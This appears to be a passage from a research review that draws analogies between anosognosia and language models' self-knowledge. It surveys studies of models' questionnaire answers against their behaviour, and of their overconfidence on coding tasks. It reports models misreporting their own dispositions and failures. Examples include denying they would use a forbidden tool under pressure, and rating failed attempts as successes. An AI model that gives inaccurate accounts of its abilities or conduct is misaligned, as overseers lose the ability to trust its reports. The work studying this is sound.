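The weight *w* is the share of the gap between forecast and rating that the patient closes. If a patient forecasts 8 and then rates the attempt at 2, his new forecast will be 2 if *w* is 1, 5 if it is one half, and 8 if it is 0. The researchers estimated *w* in two ways. The first divided the patient's confidence in his rating of the attempt by the sum of his confidence in that rating and his confidence in the old forecast. The second set *w* to 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is a score for the severity of his neglect. On the left, the estimates based on neglect came closer to the new forecasts patients gave. A patient may therefore notice a failure on his neglected side but give it little weight as evidence about himself. The evidence for this is weak because each patient made only one attempt on each side and the difference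 between the sides was barely significant (p = 0.04).

Patients may also be slow to revise beliefs that have nothing to do with their bodies. In *The riddle of anosognosia*, Vocat, Saj and Vuilleumier (2013) asked patients and healthy people to guess a word after each of a series of increasingly helpful clues, and to rate their confidence in each guess. The anosognosic patients were overconfident while the clues were still too vague, and they often kept a guess that a new clue contradicted. General problems with reasoning or memory did not account for this. The patients were probably not protecting themselves from a painful truth either, because the answers to the riddles had no painful implications for them.

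All of the patients did find the right word after the last clue, which gave it away. This is a problem for the explanation, because an arm that never moves is about as clear as a clue can be. A general failure to update beliefs should also make patients deny all their new disabilities, yet some deny one and describe the others accurately. Vocat and colleagues propose only that the failure contributes to anosognosia when a patient has also lost movement, sensation or attention. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* describes a similar theory of delusions in general, in which one deficit produces a strange idea and another stops the person from rejecting it as implausible.

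If a language model fails to update in this way, repeated failure will leave its general self-report unchanged. A model normally carries nothing from one conversation to the next unless a person or a tool adds it to the context, so the failures and the questions about them have to be in the same context. A researcher could let a model fail at five similar tasks, show it the results, and then ask how the last attempt went, how likely the next is to succeed, and how good the model is at such tasks in general. The results from Kirsch's patients suggest that the model would describe the last attempt accurately but barely change its other answers.

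Some persistence is reasonable, though. Suppose a forecaster starts at 90% and holds that estimate as firmly as if she had seen nine successes in ten tries. After five straight failures, she would have nine successes in fifteen tries, so her estimate should still be 60%. A model that drops to 60% may therefore be updating well, but one that stays at 90% would fit the prediction.

### Denial with a motive

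In the 1950s Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn argued that denial protects patients from a truth too painful to admit. In their theory, how a person coped with trouble before the stroke shapes how he responds to the paralysis. Anosognosic patients do tend to report less depression than other stroke patients, and some become depressed as their awareness returns.

Besharati, Forkel and colleagues (2014), in *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, tried to change patients' awareness by changing their mood. Eight anosognosic patients and eight aware ones did a language test unrelated to movement. In the easy part, they supplied the obvious last word of a sentence, and the experimenter praised them. In the hard part, they finished each sentence with an unrelated word, and the experimenter made remarks like "You are not performing very well." Before and after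 each part, the patients answered seven questions about their weakness and ability to move, for a total score from 0 (fully aware) to 7.

After the criticism, the anosognosic patients' scores improved by about 2.6 points on average, compared with about 0.8 for the aware patients, who had much less room to improve. The researchers excluded one aware patient as an outlier. Praise brought no improvement. One woman who had insisted that she could raise her left arm and clap said after the criticism, "I don't think I can move this arm now, it feels weak." Two further patients heard the criticism before the praise and showed the same pattern, so the order does not explain the result. But the criticism always came with the hard task, so struggling with the task may have contributed to the improvement. When the researchers retested the patients one to three days later, the improvement had gone.

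The criticism may have broken through a defence, as Weinstein and Kahn's theory might suggest. But someone who denies a paralysis to protect himself might instead deny it more firmly after an insult, and Besharati and colleagues point out that the theory could have predicted either result. They suggest instead that damage to the insula and the basal ganglia weakens the bodily and motivational signals that would normally lead a person to revise his beliefs about himself. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou mention that cold water in the ear, which stimulates the organs of balance, can make anosognosia disappear temporarily. This is also hard to reconcile with a motive, because there is no obvious reason why cold water should make the truth less painful.

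A language model doesn't need feelings to show a similar pattern. Developers usually train a model on a large body of text and then reward it for answers that people or automatic tests prefer. If the people rating its answers like a confident assistant, training may make the model claim more ability without making it more capable. This explanation predicts that self-reports will change with what training rewards. A researcher should predict the direction of the change in advance, because otherwise the theory could fit any result. She could train two copies of a model, rewarding one for describing itself confidently and the other for describing itself modestly. The first should claim more ability than the second, even if they do equally well on the tasks.

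That result alone would not show that either copy was denying anything, since a model with no information about its abilities could learn to boast just as easily. To resemble motivated denial, the boastful copy would also have to act as if it had a more accurate estimate of its abilities than the one it reports. For example, it might avoid tasks it would fail, even though training had not rewarded it for choosing one task over another.

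### Knowledge that does not reach speech

A patient's brain may detect the paralysis and use the information to guide his behaviour without making it available to the processes that produce his answers. The psychologist Daniel Schacter connected anosognosia with this kind of implicit knowledge in *Toward a cognitive neuropsychology of awareness* (1990). He defined it as knowledge that a person expresses in performing a task "unintentionally and with little or no phenomenal awareness" (quoted in Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou, *Restoring awareness*, 2014). In Schacter's model of the mind, separate systems handle different kinds of information, and each normally passes its results to a shared system for conscious awareness. If damage cuts one of these connections, that system's information can still affect what the person does, but he cannot report it.

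Moro's 2013 commentary, *The interaction between implicit and explicit awareness in anosognosia*, describes a more detailed model proposed by Daniel Mograbi and Robin Morris. In this model, comparators check how a person has just performed against a "personal data base", a lasting store of what he knows about himself and his abilities. Damage to the two types of comparator is meant to explain both the varieties of anosognosia and the gaps between implicit and explicit awareness. Some patients with Alzheimer's disease, for instance, react emotionally to failures that they deny. The personal data base also helps explain why a patient might admit a failure and deny the problem again the next day. He may be briefly aware of the failure without the lasting record changing.

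This explanation fits the patients in Moro's grasping experiment who said they would use both hands but took hold nearer the middle. There is also some evidence from brain scans. Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou describe a 2010 study in which six anosognosic patients showed implicit awareness and one did not. The patient who did not had more damage in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Implicit awareness may therefore depend on cortical areas that were intact in the other six, though a comparison with one patient can only suggest this.

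The explanation's main weakness is that it nearly restates what it is supposed to explain. Saying that knowledge exists but does not reach speech adds little without an account of where the connection breaks or when the information will get through. Moro suggests that emergent awareness may link implicit and explicit awareness, but in her group's grasping experiment, patients who showed more emergent awareness tended to show less implicit awareness.

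Language models offer a better chance to test the idea, because researchers can examine what happens inside them. As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from them whether, for example, the model's next answer will be wrong. If a model has knowledge that does not reach its self-reports, researchers should be able to detect a fault from its activations or choices even when the model does not report it.

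Even a successful probe would not show that a model uses information about its own damage. Damage to the weights changes the activations, so a probe may be able to tell a damaged copy from an intact one even if nothing in the model makes use of the difference. Similarly, a brain scan can show a doctor that a patient has had a stroke without showing that the patient knows it. The model's choices are better evidence, and the evidence would be stronger still if altering the activations that the probe reads also changed those choices.

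The researcher also has to ask about the fault plainly and in several ways. If a model was never asked whether its arithmetic had got worse, its failure to report the decline doesn't count as denial.

### Seeing oneself from outside

Some patients answer differently when the same question is asked from another person's point of view. In Marcel's 2004 study, patients who said they could walk as well as before recognised the problem when asked how well the examiner would walk in their present state. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou point out that both questions require the same knowledge of the patient's legs. If a faulty comparator had made that knowledge unavailable, patients should have answered both questions wrongly.

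*Awareness is in the eye of the observer* (2022) reports a more systematic test with 17 anosognosic patients and 17 aware ones. The anosognosic patients showed more awareness of their own paralysis when the questions took a third-person view. In a second experiment, the patients judged the abilities of a stooge playing a patient. Point of view made no difference to these judgments, and the anosognosic patients were if anything less accurate than the aware ones. The improvement in the first experiment therefore came from considering their own bodies from outside, rather than from thinking about somebody else.

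An earlier study found that anosognosic patients are unusually poor at taking another person's point of view, so it is surprising that an outside view helps them. Perhaps they can use one when a question supplies it but seldom adopt one themselves. They may also find it less threatening to say that the examiner would be unable to walk than to say that they are, in which case motivated denial would explain the effect.

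The most dramatic case is a woman with severe anosognosia whom Fotopoulou and three colleagues described in 2009. They filmed her while an examiner asked about her condition and told her to reach for his hand with her left arm. She reached with her right arm instead and fell silent. When the examiner pressed her, she admitted she had used her right hand, but did nothing when he asked whether she could do it with the left. After she watched the recording, she suddenly and permanently became aware of her paralysis. The only other change the researchers noticed was that her mood became much worse. She later told them she had kept hoping she could move.

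The video changed her point of view, but she also watched it after the attempt was over, when she no longer intended to move the arm. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou note that the absence of that intention might alone have restored her awareness, which would favour the comparator explanation. She recovered so completely that nobody could test the two possibilities separately. Her remark about hoping also gives some support to motivated denial.

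If a model's failure is confined to the first-person view, it should judge the same work better when the work appears to be someone else's. A researcher could show a model a program it wrote earlier, once labelled as its own and once as a colleague's, and ask how likely the program is to run correctly. The two prompts should otherwise be identical, because if only the first included the model's notes from writing the program, the two judgements would rest on different information.

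The prediction requires the model to distinguish working programs from faulty ones better when they carry a colleague's name, not just to give lower estimates. Suppose that two of four programs work, and the model gives all four a 90% chance of working when they carry its own name and a 60% chance when they carry a colleague's. Its overconfidence falls from 40 points to 10, but its AUROC remains 0.5 because the working and faulty programs still get the same estimate. Estimates of 80% for the colleague's working programs and 40% for the faulty ones would fit the prediction. The 2022 experiment suggests a second test, in which the researcher asks the model how well an outside observer would expect it to do.

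### Which explanations predict reluctance

If a comparator failure makes a patient mistake his intention to move for actual movement, he has no reason to avoid a task that needs both hands. Ramachandran's patients chose such tasks. This explanation therefore predicts wrong reports but not reluctance. An AI model with a similar fault should accept the next task as readily as the last.

Failed updating allows for only temporary reluctance. The patient who could not put on gloves might refuse to try again that afternoon and still believe that it would be easy at home. A model with the same deficit would avoid only tasks like those it had already failed in the same context. If it avoided such tasks from the start, something else would have to be the cause.

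A failure of the first-person view does not predict reluctance either, if the patient decides what to do from the same viewpoint that misleads him. But it does imply that he has information he normally leaves out of his reports, since a different question can bring it out. The same would be true of a model that recognised a fault in its work only when the work was presented as someone else's. Comparing the model's two answers would then give evidence of unreported information, without observing its choices.

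Motivated denial and knowledge that does not reach speech both predict reluctance more directly. Motivated denial requires that some part of the patient has registered his disability, and avoiding two-handed tasks would also spare him proof of it. If knowledge guides his behaviour without reaching his speech, he may avoid these tasks or adjust to them while still saying he can do them. If either explanation is right, patients who hold back from tasks they say they can do are a useful guide to what to look for in AI systems.

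If comparator failure or failed updating explains most cases of anosognosia, the matching AI system is wrong about itself, and studying its choices will reveal little beyond what it reports. Most patients in the experiments on grasping and two-handed actions did act in line with their denial. But the explanations are not mutually exclusive, and many researchers now think that anosognosia arises from a combination of deficits that differs between patients. An AI model might likewise fit several of the predictions, and which ones it fits might vary from model to model.

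The table gives the prediction that follows from each explanation and a result that would count against it.

| Explanation | Prediction for a language model | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A comparator fails | Its reports of success follow its plan, even when the failed result is in its context | It reports its own failed steps as accurately as those of another program |
| Beliefs are not updated | It admits each failure, but its forecasts and general claims stay the same | Its forecasts fall about as far as the failures justify |
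| Denial is motivated | Its self-reports move with what training rewarded, while its choices still reflect its real abilities | Its self-reports do not follow the rewards, or its choices follow its self-reports |
| Knowledge does not reach speech | Its activations or choices reflect a fault that it does not mention when asked | Its choices take no account of the fault, or it describes the fault when asked plainly |
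| The first-person view fails | It tells good work from bad more accurately when the work appears to be another's | Its AUROC is the same whichever name is on the work |

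## Do AI models behave as their questionnaire answers say?

Models' behavior mostly does not match their questionnaire answers, and the match is best when the questionnaire is still in the conversation. The closest AI counterpart of a clinical questionnaire such as the VATA-M is a set of general questions that a model answers outside any task. Researchers have given models many of these, but most cover dispositions, such as caution or agreeableness, rather than abilities. A model that misdescribes its caution might still know what it can do, so these results are only indirect evidence about whether models know their limits. They do show how far to trust a model's general statements about itself.

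### A questionnaire written for chatbots

Most earlier studies used questionnaires written for people, such as tests of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). If a model's answers didn't match its behaviour, the reason might be that traits such as extraversion don't describe real differences between chatbots. Contreras (2026) avoided this problem in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 questions about things chatbots do, such as agreeing too readily, refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers.

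Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every question 30 times, each time in a new conversation, and their answers were very consistent. A statistical analysis grouped 100 of the questions into five traits: responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request), deference (staying within the request and withholding judgement), guardedness (caution and readiness to refuse), boldness (original and opinionated answers) and verbosity (preambles, disclaimers and offers of more help).

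To see how the models behaved, Contreras gave each of them 20 ordinary requests five times, which produced 2,500 responses. Then 151 people rated 300 of the responses on the five traits, and three AI models rated all 2,500. The human ratings correspond to the caregiver's rating in the VATA-M.

Across the 25 models, the self-reports had an average correlation of 0.09 with the human ratings. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The plausible range is −0.07 to 0.18, which rules out even a moderate link on average. The human ratings did reflect something real, because they had an average correlation of 0.51 with the AI judges' ratings. Noise in the human ratings would have limited even a perfect self-report to a correlation of 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait, but that is still far above 0.09.

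Guardedness is the most informative failure, because the human ratings were most reliable for this trait. Self-reported guardedness correlated with those ratings at −0.14. The questionnaire answers from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick placed it slightly below average in guardedness, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

Like the AUROC, these correlations would stay the same if every model exaggerated its caution by the same amount. The low figure means that self-reports would not help a user pick the more cautious of two models.

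Verbosity was a partial exception. Self-reported verbosity had a correlation of 0.40 with human ratings, about 71% of the maximum the noise would allow, although with only 25 models the plausible range still includes zero. It does not seem to reflect how much the models write, since its correlation with the number of words in their responses was only 0.12. Its correlation with how often they offered further help was higher (0.35), so it may partly reflect whether they add things nobody asked for. Contreras suggests that training rewards caution more than brevity or length, so models learn to call themselves careful however they behave. The verbosity result needs repeating with other models, because the answers to this group of questions were not very consistent with one another when Contreras left out the four OpenAI models.

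For responsiveness, self-reports had a correlation of 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. A researcher who had used only AI judges would have concluded that models describe their own responsiveness fairly well. The judges are also language models, trained on similar text and similar feedback, so a judge and the model it rates may have learned the same description of a helpful assistant. Their agreement could reflect that description rather than anything a human user would notice. Adding more AI judges would not solve this, because they could all have learned the same description.

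If self-reports, judges and people were all measuring one quality with different amounts of error, the correlation between self-reports and people should be at least as large as the other two correlations multiplied together. The judges' correlations were 0.53 with self-reports and 0.59 with people, which gives about 0.3, but the correlation between self-reports and people was only 0.18. The judges and self-reports may therefore share a bias, though with 25 models the shortfall could be chance. Differences in length and formatting did not explain the judges' agreement with the self-reports.

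The format of the questions also mattered. Sixty of the 300 questions described a scenario and offered four actions, while the rest asked how well a statement described the model. On the same topics, the models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated (an average correlation of −0.07). Part of the gap may therefore come from the survey format, if models respond differently to rating scales than to ordinary users.

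### Personality tests and matched choices

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave human personality questionnaires to twelve chat models and then tested the models on tasks adapted from psychology experiments. One was a card game that measures risk-taking. Another measured sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, by having the model answer a moral dilemma and then showing it the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion attached. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% matched the direction psychologists have found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

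At the usual threshold for significance, about 5% of the links would look significant by chance, so some of the models' answers probably do vary with their behaviour. But the answers are little use for prediction if nobody can say in advance whether a model that calls itself agreeable will give in more or less often. Larger models did somewhat better, and for Alibaba's largest Qwen model, 82% of the links ran in the same direction as in humans.

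The self-reports were much easier to change than the behaviour. When Han and colleagues told the models to take on an agreeable character, the models rated themselves as far more agreeable but showed no detectable increase in sycophancy. They also compared six models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The later versions described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic. If denial in models is motivated by what training rewards, their self-reports should shift in this way. But Han and colleagues did not give the earlier versions the behavioural tasks, so the training may have changed the models' behaviour too.

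A general trait may have too little to do with behavior in a card game. To link the questionnaire and the behavior more closely, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) built the test situations in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* from questionnaire statements. For example, they turned a statement about trying to see the other person's side when upset into a recommendation that people should do so. The models rated how much they agreed, and also advised users in realistic scenarios with two options, one that followed the recommendation and one that went against it. Three people checked each of the 2,262 scenarios, and ten others chose the option they preferred.

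The researchers compared self-reports with advice using only the scenarios that divided people. A model that generally recommends seeing the other person's side might advise against it when that person's view is plainly harmful, as almost anyone would, and it would be unfair to count that as a contradiction.

All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. These results are hard to compare directly because the middle of a seven-point scale does not correspond to choosing the impulsive option in half of any particular set of scenarios. The researchers had also told the models to commit to one option, which may have ruled out the more cautious answers they would normally give. Comparing how the models rank on each measure gives better evidence because it does not require the two scales to match.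 In this comparison too, the self-reports often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive, assertive or empathetic advice.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, estimated the size of the gap for nine models with publicly downloadable weights. They wrote 3,200 scenarios, each with two sensible options, covering 20 patterns of behaviour such as being organised or taking financial risks. On average, a model's questionnaire score differed by 22.7 percentage points from how often it chose the matching option. The gap was at least 25 points for about a third of the combinations of model and pattern. These figures are rough because they treat a point on a rating scale as equal to a point in a rate of choices.

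The gap was largest, at 47.5 points, for acting rashly when upset, where models often reported more impulsiveness than they showed. Taubenfeld's models erred in the opposite direction. A general tendency to self-report too favorably would not explain both results, though the two studies used different scenarios and mostly different kinds of model.

Liu and colleagues also found that a model's behaviour depended on whether it was choosing for itself, advising someone about daily life, advising someone about a task or carrying out the task. Its choices were very consistent within each setting, but the rate at which it chose an option differed by an average of 23.4 points between the settings where it chose that option most and least often. There may be no single level of, say, organisation for a self-report to get right. A model could accurately describe how it gives advice but be wrong about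 how it carries out tasks.

### When the answers do predict behaviour

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether the questions in their own earlier study had been too broad. Even in people, broad personality traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with a specific behaviour, whereas intentions about that behaviour correlate at about 0.47. So they replaced statements about being a cautious person with statements about flipping cards carefully in a particular game. They based the new questions on the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people's attitudes, the social pressure they feel and their sense of control shape their intentions, which in turn predict what they do.

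They tested 11 models on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty about confidence and implicit bias. Each model answered the questions and did the tasks under 54 combinations of settings, including different opening instructions and two versions of the questionnaire that favoured opposite ways of behaving. The correlations therefore show whether a model's behaviour changed along with its answers, whereas Contreras's correlations compare different models.

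When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation between answers and behaviour was 0.40 for the first three behaviours, which is within the usual range for people. Correlations between Big Five scores and behaviour stayed close to zero under the same conditions. Answers to specific questions matched behaviour better, but there are two very different possible reasons for this.

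The first is a common cause. Something in the model's weights may shape both what the model says about a behaviour and how it behaves. If so, its answers should still match its behaviour when the questionnaire and the task are in separate conversations.

The second is priming. Suppose a model has just said that it intends to stick to its own view, and then a user disagrees with it. That answer is still in the context, and the model tends to continue the text in a way that fits it. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a way of behaving often went on to adopt it without being told to. A match produced this way comes from the questionnaire and should disappear in a new conversation. Moro's grasping experiment benefited from having the patient's statement and action moments apart, but with a language model, the same timing lets the statement influence the action.

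The table shows the results when the researchers separated the two. The last column gives the correlation between a model's behaviour with and without the questionnaire in the conversation.

| Behaviour | Answers and behaviour, same conversation | Answers and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour with and without the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
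| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The sycophancy results fit the idea that the questionnaire primed the models' behaviour. Their questionnaire answers were fairly similar in both arrangements, but their behaviour changed completely when the questionnaire was removed. Most of the correlation for honesty remained, which suggests a common cause, although the researchers call this conclusion provisional because they could not apply one of their main checks to the honesty task.

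In the implicit bias task, a model sorts words in ways that can reveal stereotypes. The more strongly a model stated an intention to avoid bias, the more stereotypically it tended to sort. The pattern was just as strong when the statement and the task were in separate conversations. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that training probably produced both the statement and the behaviour. A self-report can therefore misrepresent behaviour even when both have the same cause.

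The models behind these averages differed widely. Only two of the 11, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation across the four behaviours when the conversations were separate. The correlation for the large Qwen model that had done best in the earlier study fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving models a character to play made their self-reports more consistent but did not restore the match between self-reports and behaviour in any of them.

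People usually use a questionnaire to predict how a model will behave in conversations that don't include it, so the results from separate conversations matter more. Of the four behaviours, honesty about confidence is the closest to knowledge of limits, but the questionnaire measured the model's attitude to expressing confidence carefully. A model could have the right attitude and act on it without knowing, before it sees a question, which subjects it is good at.

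### What models say they can do

Few studies ask models general questions about their abilities and then test those abilities. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) did so in *Strangers to Themselves*, as part of a larger project on nine models, three of which they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They described a type of exam question to each model and asked how often it would answer correctly in various school and university subjects. They then measured its accuracy on 20 questions per subject.

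The models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.06 with the results. The average scores of the other models predicted the same results with a correlation of 0.83, because language models largely do badly on the same subjects. A model could therefore have predicted its results well by knowing only which subjects are hard for models like it. When the models were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was only 0.10, so they did not show that general knowledge either. They did better when they had to choose between two subjects (0.29). They also predicted higher scores for themselves than for AI agents in general.

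Models sometimes appear to underrate themselves. In *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025) gave ten models the General Self-Efficacy Scale, which has ten statements about coping with problems, each rated from 1 to 4. People average about 29.6 out of 40. The models averaged 22.9 when they hadn't done a task first, and only Grok 4 scored above the human average. In other conversations, all ten models correctly answered all six test questions, three on maths and three on common sense.

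The models' low total scores look less like underrating when their ratings of individual statements are considered. The models rated themselves lowest, barely above the minimum, on getting their way when someone opposes them, and highest, at about 3.5 out of 4, on finding several solutions to a problem. Training that teaches chatbots to disclaim human qualities could lower the total without making a model any less confident in its maths. The six questions are also too easy to show any model's limits, since every model gets them all right.

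Qwen3-30B, one of the ten, is a better example. It gave every statement the lowest rating, including those about solving problems, for a total of 10. When it answered the maths questions first, it scored itself 30. A smaller Qwen model's total fell from 29 to 19 after the maths questions, although it too had answered them correctly. Repeating the questionnaire under the same conditions nearly always produced the same ratings, so random variation is unlikely to explain such large changes. A model's general self-report can evidently depend on what the model has just been doing, and the change may not make the report more accurate.

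Other studies report exaggerated claims, though the evidence is thinner. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that almost all its models rated themselves near the "knowledgeable" and "competent" ends of rating scales. It contrasts these ratings with confident falsehoods, such as the nonexistent court cases ChatGPT gave a lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*. But a knowledgeable person can also make things up, so the contrast does not show that the ratings are wrong.

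*Mirage of Mastery* (2025) tests whether models' judgements of which tasks they can do stay the same when the tasks are altered slightly. All the models changed their judgement in more than 45% of cases. The researchers interpret this as overestimation, and suggest that models are confident about a task because they have memorised a solution to a similar one. A model that judges the first version feasible and the second infeasible is inconsistent, but it may have been right about the first and underestimated itself on the second. Only its performance on both versions could show which judgements were correct.

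Models also often underestimate their speed. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) compared models' estimates of how many seconds they would take on each of 68 tasks with their actual times. GPT-5's estimates were typically about six times the actual time and GPT-4o's nearly four times, while two small open-weight models tended to guess too low. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, October 2026) found that newer agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, still mostly overestimated how long they would take.

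These questions concerned particular tasks, but they suggest where general claims may come from. Many of the long estimates would have been about right for a person doing the same work. A model's training data includes a lot about how long people take, but the model has no direct measure of its own speed, which depends on the computer it runs on. When asked whether they will succeed, models tend instead to overestimate themselves. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, and *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models choose to answer more questions than they can solve. A single bias towards modesty or boasting would not explain both errors.

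### Do models know more than their answers reveal?

Questionnaires alone cannot show whether a model has better information than it reports, but Blandfort and Pawar added several controls that help. Across their nine evaluations, which included lying under pressure and giving in to a user's objections, general self-reports had an average correlation of 0.04 with behaviour.

Asking about AI agents in general raised the average to 0.16. The difference was larger in a test of whether an agent under pressure would use a forbidden tool. The models almost uniformly denied that they would use it themselves, and these answers did not predict their behaviour. When asked about AI agents in general, they gave more varied answers, which correlated at 0.26 with their own behaviour. This resembles the way the patients recognised their paralysis when asked about it from a third-person view.

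The resemblance is limited, because the patients improved only in judging themselves, whereas the models' knowledge seems to be about AI assistants in general. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact test questions and asked them to predict their own behaviour, the predictions correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models. If the models drew on private information about themselves, the first figure should be clearly higher.

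The researchers also gave six of the models a way to admit to a behaviour indirectly. Each model saw a list of behaviours and reported only how many of them it would engage in. By comparing answers for lists with and without a sensitive behaviour, the researchers could estimate how likely the model was to engage in it. This technique can draw more honest answers from people, but the estimates for the models had a correlation of 0.00 with their behaviour. Embarrassment or a trained reluctance to confess is therefore unlikely to be the only reason the models' self-reports are inaccurate. However, all these methods rely on what a model says, so they could not detect information that affects only its choices.

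Blandfort and Pawar suggest why general questions may be especially difficult. A model's accuracy on chemistry questions depends on many separate answers, and the model doesn't compute it while producing any one of them. Ordinary training doesn't reward the model for keeping track, either. With a specific chemistry question in its context, the model is at least processing something relevant to whether it will answer correctly. When the researchers showed models the actual exam questions, the correlation between predicted and real accuracy rose from 0.06 to 0.43. Predictions about AI agents in general did almost as well, at 0.40, so the models may only have been judging how hard the questions were.

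## Do models judge their chances better once they face a real task?

Seeing a specific task helps models judge their chances, but doing the task helps much less reliably, and most models stay overconfident throughout. A model would show the equivalent of emergent awareness if its stated confidence became more accurate during the task or just after it. Researchers have looked for this mainly in programming, where tests hidden from the model can show whether an attempt succeeded.

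### Before the work starts

In the first of their three experiments, Barkan and colleagues showed Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 short Python tasks. Each model read a task and, without solving it, gave the probability that it would succeed in a single attempt. The prompt warned that a confident forecast followed by a failure would be a very serious mistake. The model attempted the task separately. The researchers switched off the hidden reasoning that some models do before answering, because a model could have used it to solve the task first and then based its forecast on the result.

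Every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the tasks better than chance. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily from the least capable to the most capable, and AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks the tasks, tended to rise. The Llama and GPT models showed neither trend. The Claude models had more room to improve, since most of them ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models did.

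*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked newer models for the same kind of forecast on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, was overconfident by 13 points on one set of tasks and 15 on another. Two small models were overconfident by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32. In this case, at least, the forecasts seem to have reflected how the task looked rather than which model would attempt it.

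On another task, Qwen3.5-9B estimated its chance of success at 18%, and it succeeded once in 32 attempts. But when it reviewed those attempts, it rated 31 of them as successes. Its forecast was much more accurate than its judgement of the finished work, which is the reverse of emergent awareness.

### While the work goes on

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested ten models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in open-source programs. A model could make up to 70 tool calls per task, such as opening a file or running a command. After each call, it estimated its chance of eventually fixing the problem, and it gave a last estimate after submitting its work. The researchers told the models in the prompt that accurate estimates mattered more than success.

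Most models did not estimate their chances better as they became familiar with each task, although the researchers had expected them to. Four of the five OpenAI models had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting than after their first step, but none of the five Claude models did. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

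The Sonnet models' AUROC rose in the early steps and later fell below its starting point. They quickly became confident about tasks they went on to solve, which helped them tell successes from failures. But their confidence also gradually rose on tasks they went on to fail, until much of the difference was gone. Several Sonnet models again became better at telling the two apart when they reviewed what they had submitted. This is a small sign of emergent awareness, though the improvement did little more than reverse the earlier decline.

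The procedure may have kept the estimates from changing much, because each model's earlier estimates stayed in its context. A model that has already written "85%" several times may write a similar estimate again just for consistency.

### An assessor that did not do the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had one run of a model attempt a task and a separate run of the same model estimate the chance of success. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection in which a solution changes about 107 lines of code on average. Depending on the condition, the estimating run saw the task before any work began, a record of the work so far, or the finished patch (the set of changes to the code). It could read files but not run tests.

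The table gives the average estimate at each stage, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Stage | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
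| Finished patch | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| Finished patch, after a search for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

After seeing the finished patch, the assessors estimated success rates of 73%, 77% and 61%, but the true rates were 35%, 22% and 27%. All three also ranked the tasks slightly less accurately than they had before the work started. With only 100 tasks, each of these declines could be due to chance, but they are consistent with Qwen3.5-9B's misjudged attempts.

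Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the assessor from the difficulty of the task. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the assessor gave the agent a 45% chance of success and pointed out that it would need the exact name of an option but could not look it up. After reading a tidy patch, the assessor gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

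During the work, confidence fell in 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's, a pattern the researchers call "cold feet". It resembles the reluctance of someone who grows doubtful halfway through a job and may want to stop or hand it over. But the drop did almost nothing to distinguish successes from failures, because confidence fell about as far on both. Claude's fell slightly further on its successes (46 points) than on its failures (38 points). A manager who took over every task that Claude's assessor came to doubt would take over no larger a share of the failures than of the successes.

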